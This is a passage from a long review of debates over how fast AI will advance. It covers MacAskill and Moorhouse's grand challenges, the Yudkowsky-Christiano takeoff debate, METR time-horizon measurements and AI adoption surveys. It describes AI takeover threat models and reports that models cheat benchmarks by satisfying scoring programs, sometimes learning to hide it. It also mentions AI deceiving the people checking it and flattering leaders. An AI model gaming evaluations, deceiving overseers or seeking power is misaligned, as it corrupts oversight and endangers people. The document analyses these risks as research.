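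This view depends on robots, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to bring an *industrial explosion*, in which automated factories build more automated factories. They calculate that a $100,000 robot could replace a worker on $50,000 a year, work about five times the hours, and pay for itself within six months. The calculation assumes the robot is as good as the worker, but they compared the general dexterity of robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person.

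They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if nobody agrees to slow down. That seems too confident, because the result depends heavily on a value of σ that they assumed. But a smaller speed-up, such as thirty years of progress in ten, would still be serious.

### What would go wrong

MacAskill and Moorhouse list ten *grand challenges*: AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power, lock-in of values, digital minds, space, competitive pressure, damage to public reasoning, abundance, and unknown unknowns. A development qualifies if people's decisions about it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference between extinction and the best possible outcome. This low threshold partly explains why the list is so long.

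Some weapons would become easier to make and others more plentiful. Cheaper gene synthesis would reduce the skill needed to engineer a pathogen. A drone the size of a large beetle could carry poison or explosives, and one for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so a government might build them in secret. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a war with today's nuclear arsenals would cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but a vastly larger industrial base could produce far more warheads. A defensive invention could also start a war, because a country that expects its rival to complete a working missile shield has a reason to attack first.

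Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or change sides. A loyal automated army and civil service would remove that check, so a coup would need far fewer people.

Accelerating growth could also concentrate power, because it turns a fixed head start into a growing proportional lead. If two economies instead grew exponentially at the same rate, the leader would stay ahead by the same proportion. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, two economies follow the curve e^(t²), with one a single period ahead. The leader is 2.7 times as large as the other at the start, 20 times as large after one period, and almost 150 times as large after two.

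Whoever gained power this way could keep it for a very long time. Human supporters have doubts, grow old and raise children who disagree with them, but a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce from that copy. Automated enforcement could also hold two countries to a treaty that both had come to regret.

Digital minds raise a different problem, because AI may come to have morally important experiences without anyone being able to tell. Companies will want to sell companions that act as though they have feelings, but they will also have reasons to train AI to deny having any, so its behaviour will be poor evidence either way. Giving AI rights also has dangers. If every copy of an AI had a vote, the AI that copied itself fastest would win elections. But denying AI any legal way to pursue its aims would give it more reason to deceive people.

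Whoever reaches space first could gain an advantage over everyone else. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country or company that captured even a little of the rest could dominate all others without attacking them.

Competition would make most of these problems worse. Countries that skipped safety tests would grow fastest, and more careful ones would feel pressure to copy them. Governments and firms might also hand over one job after another to AI that did it better, until people had little influence left, even though nobody had chosen that outcome.

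Public reasoning could fail if people believe persuasive falsehoods, or if they learn to distrust every clever argument and so ignore true ones. AI could also improve public reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months.

Abundance is on the list because people could waste it or share it badly. Richer societies tend to spend more on safety, so it would help if the wealth came before the worst dangers.

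Most of these are plausible mechanisms rather than forecasts, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't give each one a probability. Their best reason for considering the problems together is that solving one can make another worse. A single international project to build advanced AI would face less pressure to cut corners, but its leaders would have extraordinary power. Surveillance meant to catch people making bioweapons can also help a dictator find people organising against him.

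### Whether invention itself is dangerous

The last item, unknown unknowns, is hard to argue for because nobody can give an example. Bostrom made a general case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, but Bostrom thought this was mostly luck, since they can't put a ball back.

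Nuclear weapons were his main example. Building one takes rare material and a large industrial effort, but physicists in the 1930s had no way to know that it would. If passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion, anyone with a grudge could have destroyed a city, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

In Bostrom's other cases, which don't require a lone murderer, a technology might reward whichever country attacked first, or make it profitable for millions of people to each do a little damage. Scientists can also be wrong about what they are testing. In 1954 the American bomb test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

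The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom called its *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent individual crimes, no authority can reliably settle disputes between countries, and people's motives vary so much that some will do terrible things. Bostrom claimed only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. His possible remedies included extremely effective policing and global governance, either of which could lead to the permanent tyranny that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear.

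Faster progress does not by itself increase the number of possible technologies that would, by default, destroy civilization. Suppose that each year's worth of progress carries a 0.1% chance of discovering one. A century's worth then carries a risk of about 9.5%, whether it takes a hundred years or ten. Compressing it into ten years increases the total risk only if people would have used the other ninety to prepare. They might have prepared for a danger they could foresee, such as engineered pathogens, but the extra time would help against a complete surprise only if it had also produced better general defences.

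### The case that one crisis would end everything

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss AI takeover only briefly, because others have written about it at length. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the strongest case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). If they are right, superintelligence would kill everyone before most of the other challenges mattered.

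Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into it, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour during training. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that this is a bit like growing an organism. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare it to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes and gave them a taste for sweet food because it provided energy. People later invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but provide almost no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might want something that went along with helpfulness only while the AI was weak.

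The argument continues that a superintelligence would pursue its goals very effectively, and that hardly any goals are best served by keeping people alive and free. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) says this of most goals such a machine could have. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the book's website, argues that even an AI that valued truth above everything would be lethal, because happy, healthy people are not an efficient way to discover truths. The AI would not need to hate anyone. Soares said people would die "as a side effect".

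Finally, there may be only one chance to get superintelligence right. Adler emphasises in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider the problem impossible. Engineers usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again, but the first failure with a superintelligence could leave no one alive to try again. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

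Much of that confidence depends on the assumption that slightly wrong aims would be fatal. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that strange aims are a concern, but points out that people don't have to build AI with long-term goals that would turn out well if the AI pursued them to the extreme. He is also less worried about AI of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make its successors safe.

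In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill called the risk of AI takeover high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%", and said he had put it at 1–10% on a podcast. He may be more optimistic than some people with a similar outlook partly because he expects a smaller jump. His best guess is that fully automated AI research would produce three to five years of AI progress in one year, though he gives a 10–20% chance to much larger software explosions.

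These probabilities determine how much the rest of the list matters. If superintelligence has a 90% chance of killing everyone, the challenges that come after it matter in only one future out of ten, compared with nineteen out of twenty if the chance is 5%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject what they call the "all or nothing" view, which holds that people will lose everything if they fail to align AI, and that AI will solve their other problems if they succeed. They object mainly to the second claim, because an AI that faithfully obeys its owner will also obey an owner who wants to be a dictator. Their paper came out six months before the book, so it is not a reply.

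Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide. In his review of their book, MacAskill called a ban extremely unlikely and warned that a badly designed one could let slower developers catch up. He prefers many smaller measures, including some that would slow an intelligence explosion. One critic replied that small measures would not add up to decades of delay, or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone. That reply is strong if the risk is above 90%, but at 5% many small reductions could be well worth having.

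### Whether later AI could solve the problems

MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree with the view that people should work only on alignment and leave the other challenges to an aligned superintelligence. They see little point in a long manual search for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better, and limited value in preparing for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late.

But some problems would arrive before AI that could help solve them. People planning a coup already have money, contacts and perhaps an army, so they could succeed with AI much weaker than an AI would need to be to seize power by itself. This is MacAskill and Moorhouse's most convincing case, because a superintelligence built afterwards would belong to the people who had carried out the coup, and they would order it not to restore the balance of power even though it could.

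Other opportunities disappear early. Before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China could each promise to share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to share. However, the winner might be strong enough to break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible would be very hard, though they hope AI could help.

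Some preparations take years. Countries negotiate treaties slowly, and the main treaty on outer space has lasted almost sixty years with little change, so a bad treaty could still be in force during an intelligence explosion. Politicians and company heads also usually serve for years, so the people in power when the explosion starts will probably stay in power throughout it.

AI help might also fail to reach the people who need it. Procurement rules and secrecy requirements already made it hard for many American and British officials to use the best AI models in early 2025. Leaders might ignore advice they disliked, or companies might sell them an AI that flattered them.

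Yudkowsky and Soares have a more basic objection to relying on later AI for alignment. They argue that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust with it. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure that work done with help from almost human-level AI would be inadequate. Neither side can settle this yet, because it depends on whether AI becomes useful for safety research before it can deceive the people checking it.

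The risk of deferring problems also depends on how quickly AI improves. If AI went from matching researchers to vastly surpassing them in a few weeks, powerful AI help would arrive almost immediately, and few crises other than loss of control would have time to happen first. If it took several years, people could misuse the intermediate systems for a long time before more advanced AI could stop them. Deferring problems is therefore riskiest when progress is very fast but not instantaneous. In either case, treaties and elections would have to come before the intelligence explosion.

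MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that governments will miss the start of the rapid progress, because each improvement will look modest. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. A government could use such a trigger only if companies had to report how much of that work AI was doing.

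## The view that progress will be fast but continuous

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected weaker AI to transform the world well before anyone built an incredibly intelligent AI. People who expect an abrupt jump often picture a world much like the present one until a single group builds a machine that nobody can match. Christiano argued that it is usually easier to work out how to do something slightly worse than how to do it properly, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI first. He expected that AI to bring almost as much economic growth and military power as the incredibly intelligent one.

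Suppose that in 2040 a company can build an AI that does the work of a thousand scientists. If Christiano is right, a year or two earlier some company will have had one that could do the work of five hundred, and before that one that could do the work of fifty, and its rivals will have had something similar. The new AI will enter a world that already uses slightly weaker ones, and its owner will be ahead of rivals who could still catch up.

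He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. Before any AI is excellent at improving AI, he argued, another will be mediocre at it, so research will speed up a little before it speeds up a lot. In reply to Yudkowsky's comparison of people with chimpanzees, he argued that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for their science or engineering, so large gains came easily when it began to favour the underlying abilities in our ancestors. AI companies have been trying to make their machines useful all along, so they should have made the easy gains along the way.

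The argument is weaker for technologies whose nearly finished versions are worthless. A bridge that reaches nine-tenths of the way across a river, for example, carries no traffic. AI that can do most of a research team's tasks is already very useful, but automating the last few could still speed up the work sharply.

### How fast "slow" is

Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling to finish before a two-year one began.

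The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Even at 5%, about the rate of the boom after the Second World War, doubling takes 14 years. Doubling in four years would require 19% growth every year, and doubling in one would require 100%. So even the slow version starts with the world economy growing faster than it ever has. But it would give people at least four years of obvious upheaval as a warning before the economy doubled in a single year.

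Davidson's model of computing power and automation also predicts fast but continuous progress. He expected the step from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks to take about three years, with far more capable AI within another year. He was very unsure, giving about a 10% chance that the first step would take less than three months and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

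### Yudkowsky's replies

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated whether AI takeoff would be sudden or gradual, partly in a live chat. Christiano was a gradualist only compared with Yudkowsky. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Christiano claimed that a slower takeoff means AI affects the world sooner, which Yudkowsky thought was misleading. On the gradual view, AI has large effects earlier relative to the date when superintelligence becomes possible, but that date itself depends on how quickly extra computing power and better designs make AI more capable. He said that, measured from 2021, gradualists usually expect the large effects later. He would have drawn the slow curve starting a little before the fast one peaks and reaching the same height some time afterwards.

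Yudkowsky also doubted that economic statistics would give warning. Builders, hospitals and schools work under rules that keep new methods out, so AI that could transform them might barely affect world output before something far more powerful existed. He therefore agreed with people who expect AI to spread slowly. Unlike them, he thought this made AI more dangerous, because if weak AI stays out of the economy, the first AI to have a large effect could be very strong.

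He had long used nuclear physics to show how a smooth change can have an abrupt result. If each neutron in a pile of uranium releases 0.99 others on average, the reaction dies out. At 1.01, it doubles every 70 generations until something stops it. Someone adding uranium one brick at a time would see little difference between the last brick before the threshold and the first one after it. The growth model for AI software behaves the same way when λ passes β.

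The two men expect much the same world until shortly before superintelligence arrives, so ordinary progress can't settle their argument. The exception is world output, which must start growing faster well before then if Christiano is right. In 2026 it was still growing at around 3% a year. If superintelligence arrived soon after that and quickly doubled the economy, his prediction would be wrong.

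### How often older technologies jumped

Christiano's argument is about technology in general, so it should hold for the past. AI Impacts checked this by looking for discontinuities in 38 trends, including the size of ships, the span of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Before measuring a jump, the researchers judged which kind of curve the trend had been following.

The researchers found ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead of its past pace, and 53 others that caused smaller or less certain jumps. About a third of the trends contained one of the large jumps. That proportion overstates how common such jumps are in technology generally, because the researchers picked many of the trends after someone suspected a jump in them.

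Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are one of the ten cases. The first, discovered in 1911, was mercury, which had to be cooled to about 4 degrees above absolute zero. By 1986 the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted was about 35 degrees, an average gain of 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 physicists found a compound that works at 93 degrees. At the old rate, that 58-degree gain would have taken about 140 years.

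How early the 1987 discovery came depends heavily on the choice of curve. If we assume the record had been rising by a constant percentage each year (2.8%, from the same figures) instead of a constant number of degrees, the discovery was only about 34 years early, which AI Impacts would call moderate. Christiano could also point out that a slightly worse version did come first, since the 35-degree material belonged to the same family of compounds. But physicists had found it only the year before, so it gave them very little warning.

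### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of whether AI is following a trend is METR's time horizon. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then has each AI model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

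| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The time horizon originally doubled about every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports that it has doubled about every three and a half months in more recent models, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year.

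There is no sign of a jump. Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. If doubling normally takes four months, Opus 4.6 was two months early. That is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, but a threshold suitable for bridges is of little use for AI. Ten years of doubling every four months would increase the time horizon from 12 hours to about six million years of full-time work. A much smaller advance would still count as "continuous" and could be more than anyone was ready for.

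### Why the readings are unreliable

METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model can't do, and it was running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major advance, at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what the tasks could measure.

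*How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks largely determined how people saw AI progress in 2025. With so few tasks, luck greatly affects the results. A model with an even chance of solving each task will solve seven on average, but could easily solve five or nine. A company could also train on similar problems, even by accident, since the topics are public.

Cheating makes this worse, because some models satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. Suppose a model honestly solves five of 14 long tasks and cheats on another four. If the evaluators count cheating as failure, its success rate is 36%, and those tasks are beyond its time horizon. If they count cheating as success, or don't notice it, its success rate is 64%, and the tasks are within its time horizon. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that models increasingly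 cheat, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. If so, a rising curve could partly reflect better-hidden cheating.

The tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task automatically, no other people or AI systems are involved, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that it does not measure reliability, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that Opus 4.6 can handle tasks of only about one hour if it has to succeed 80% of the time.

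OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own, with tasks grouped by how long they would take a person.

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's kind of curve to these figures gives a time horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is much shorter than the benchmark suggests, but it doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as the time horizon on the benchmark. If the ratio between the two stayed fixed, any given ability would arrive later, but progress would not be slower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's time horizon on real work, at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October than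 extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Both calculations depend on a few months of one company's estimates, and its researchers may have been giving their agents different work by October.

METR tried to address some of these problems with an update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

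Both additions have drawbacks. Timing people on a month-long task means paying several of them for a month each, so METR has to estimate how long the longest tasks would take, and any error carries over into the time horizon. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so people have to judge the results. In one such task, AI models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter because AI that can carry out long projects but can't tell which ones are worth doing still depends on people to choose them.

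### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. A benchmark is informative only for a while. Two models that both score 0% may be very different, and so may two that both score 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining many benchmarks together. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and assume that

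expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer looks for the values that best fit all the scores at once. This works because different models have taken some of the same benchmarks. If one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links all three tests.

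Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. The rise has been close to steady since then. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. The faster progress may not be general, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results.

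Anthropic's own version of the index is harder to interpret. Todd reports that Mythos Preview made about six months' progress in two months on that version, while outside estimates put the model on trend on Epoch's version. Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.3 if it began one model later. A single high point can't show whether progress has jumped once or has become permanently faster. A one-time jump of four months would keep AI four months ahead of the old trend, while a doubled pace would put it another year ahead every year.

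Later models made a one-off jump less likely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the models Anthropic had released could still fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate, but that the unreleased models in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could not. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst dprkay fitted both a jump and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. With so few data points, several such curves fit about equally well, but none includes anything close to a ten-year jump.

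### Christiano in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, along with the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that AI might be able to take over all AI research within several months, or that this might take several years. Within six months of that point, he wrote, algorithms could improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

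Christiano was more alarmed by November. In the lectures where he discussed cheating, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that the chance would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as giving about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He also said that the risk of losing control over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. His overall estimate may not have changed much from September's 4%, since 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% by ratio.

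Christiano called these numbers subjective and said there was no quantitative model or set of comparable past events to base them on. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or AI overthrows the government. The magazine calls the prediction of an overthrow that soon an outlier, even among people who worry about extreme risks.

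The main error he admitted was underestimating the speed of progress. He told Patel that it had been much faster than he expected, and that this was already true a year earlier. He had changed his mind further because of how well AI had recently done at research problems in mathematics and computer science, and because of recent evidence that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

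He did not say that his argument about slightly worse versions was wrong, and the measured trends do not contradict it. But the scenario he now fears would probably fail his old economic test. If a four-year doubling of world output had not begun by late 2026, it could not be complete before the end of 2030. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled the economy within a couple of years, that would be a fast takeoff by his 2018 definition, even if every model were only a little better than the last.

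Even the existing trend leaves little time. If the time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a month of full-time work in about May 2027 and a year in the summer of 2028. If it doubled every two months instead, AI would go from 12-hour tasks to year-long ones in about fifteen months. Each new model would look like a modest improvement on the one before. Thezvi adds that loss of control could also be gradual, with no single moment when people could see that it was too late to change course.

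Gradual progress gives people a chance to react only if they can slow down when they see danger. Christiano doubts that AI companies could do this safely. If a company built a very powerful model and then delayed using it, he thinks there is a good chance that the model or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. Improving security takes time, so he wants companies to slow down now, while their models are still weak enough for a delay to be safe.

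## The view that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor think the speed of the laboratories, which alarms Christiano, matters much less than people in the AI industry suppose. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did, but over decades, because people will first have to reorganise their work around it.

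They have since developed the argument in a newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. In a guide published there in September 2025, they summarised it as the claim that an AI model does good or harm when people use it, which may be long after a company builds it. Before then, other people have to design products, learn new habits, redesign organisations and change laws. Each step takes time and gives someone a chance to change course.

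This view doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to the essay "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote it, found this strange. They thought the disappointment was irrelevant to their argument, and that a breakthrough the next day would have been too.

Because Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, their view is hard to prove wrong. When critics asked what the world would look like in 2027, the two answered that it would look much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They predict more firmly that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

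### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, divides the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages and takes its examples from programming.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | A language model that can write code | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Products | A coding tool built on the model | The model can do the task, but not reliably |
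| Early adoption | People use the tool to make simple apps | People learn slowly, and some mistakes are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Each team makes its own software instead of buying it | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

Narayanan explained the limit on products in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, which he published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Suppose two AI agents each succeed at 70% of an insurer's claims, so most benchmarks would score them equally. The first always succeeds at the same kinds of claim, so the insurer can give it those and keep the rest for its staff. The second has a 30% chance of failing at any claim, so someone has to check them all, which may take as long as doing the work.

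Narayanan's team measured reliability separately from accuracy, using models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Low reliability is probably the least permanent of the limits on how fast AI spreads. Narayanan hopes reliability will keep improving, and companies can train more reliable models without waiting for courts or hospitals to change.

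Some products can improve only by failing in real use. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss how this causes delays, because developers have to wait for the failures to happen and people may not want to be test subjects. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stage, adaptation, to be the slowest. Their main historical case is the electrification of factories, a process that took 40 years. In a steam-powered factory, one enormous engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the engine with an electric power source and changing nothing else, but the results were disappointing. The large gains came when they realised that they could send electricity wherever they needed it and so arrange the machines around an assembly line. They then had to train,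 hire and manage workers differently, and governments had to write new labour laws.

Narayanan thinks companies that sell AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers are repeating the factory owners' first mistake. He also thinks the adaptation stage has hardly begun, even among programmers, who adopted AI early.

The comparison is imperfect because rebuilding a factory is expensive, while an office worker can open a new AI model in a browser on the day a company releases it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has removed one delay, but they think it has made the whole process only slightly faster, because people still have to change how they work. A single historical case isn't enough to estimate the size of that speedup.

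### The weak-links argument

Economists have a more exact version of the argument. Suppose a clerk spends four hours a day reading insurance claims and four hours phoning the people who made them, and every claim needs both. If AI reads all the claims instantly, the clerk can spend the whole day on the phone and settle twice as many. Better reading software can't raise that figure any further, because the phone calls already take up the whole day.

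If AI takes over a share s of the time a job requires, the job can be done at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

| Share of the time AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| One-third | 1.5 times |
| Half | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, testing and maintaining it, and understanding it well enough to be responsible for it. On that estimate, perfect coding agents would make an engineer at most 1.5 times as productive until the agents could also help with the other two-thirds.

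At the bottom of the table, however, going from 90% to 99% raises the limit from 10 to 100. An economy could therefore change slowly for decades while AI took over most of the work, then very quickly as it took over the last few tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a model of the American economy on this idea. They combine the output of many tasks like this:

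Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. When σ is below 1, a plentiful task can't make up for a scarce one. If σ is 0.5 and there are only two tasks, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). With 2 units of each task, total output is 1. Increasing the first task's output tenfold raises total output to about 1.8, and increasing it without limit raises total output only to 2.

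In the model, automation can also take a long time to pay off even when firms adopt it promptly. A firm replaces a worker with a machine once the machine is just as cheap. If both cost $10 per unit of work, the firm saves nothing on the day it switches. The savings come later because machines improve faster than people do, by at least three percentage points a year according to Jones and Tonetti's estimate. If the machine's cost falls by 3% a year while the worker's stays the same, the machine will cost about $5.40 per unit after twenty years.

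Those savings add up if firms keep automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, and used ever-better machines only for tasks they had already automated, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate depends on knowing which tasks firms automated each year. Nobody had recorded this, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool, a way of measuring that they call "heroic".

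They then run the model forward under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation across American business, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

The first result can't settle whether AI will be like earlier technologies, because that likeness is an assumption of the model. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the second result. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much earlier and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Jones and Tonetti defend the weak-links view, but even 13% growth would double an economy in less than six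 years, a faster boom than any large economy has ever had.

### How far AI has spread

The best American figures come from a survey in which the US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using it six months later. TechInformed (2026), citing a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study, gives just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

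These figures are not comparable with earlier ones because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The old question asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and the new one asks about "any of its business functions". A bakery that uses AI only to write job advertisements should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

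*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the question changed. Under the new question, adoption rose by one-sixth, from about 18% at the end of 2025 to about 21% roughly half a year later. At the earlier pace, it would have grown by almost a third over the same period. Growth may have slowed, but the difference might also arise because firms take up AI at different rates for advertising and for production.

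Estimates of AI use also depend on whether they count firms or workers, because a company with 50,000 employees and a shop with two each count as one firm. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms were using AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. In a separate survey that Allen cites, about 41% of people said they used generative AI for work.

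| What the survey counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| People who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | about 41% |

None of these figures measures how much people use AI, or for what. Narayanan reported in his 2025 slides that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each of those hours about 25% more productive. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the share of hours is probably higher now.

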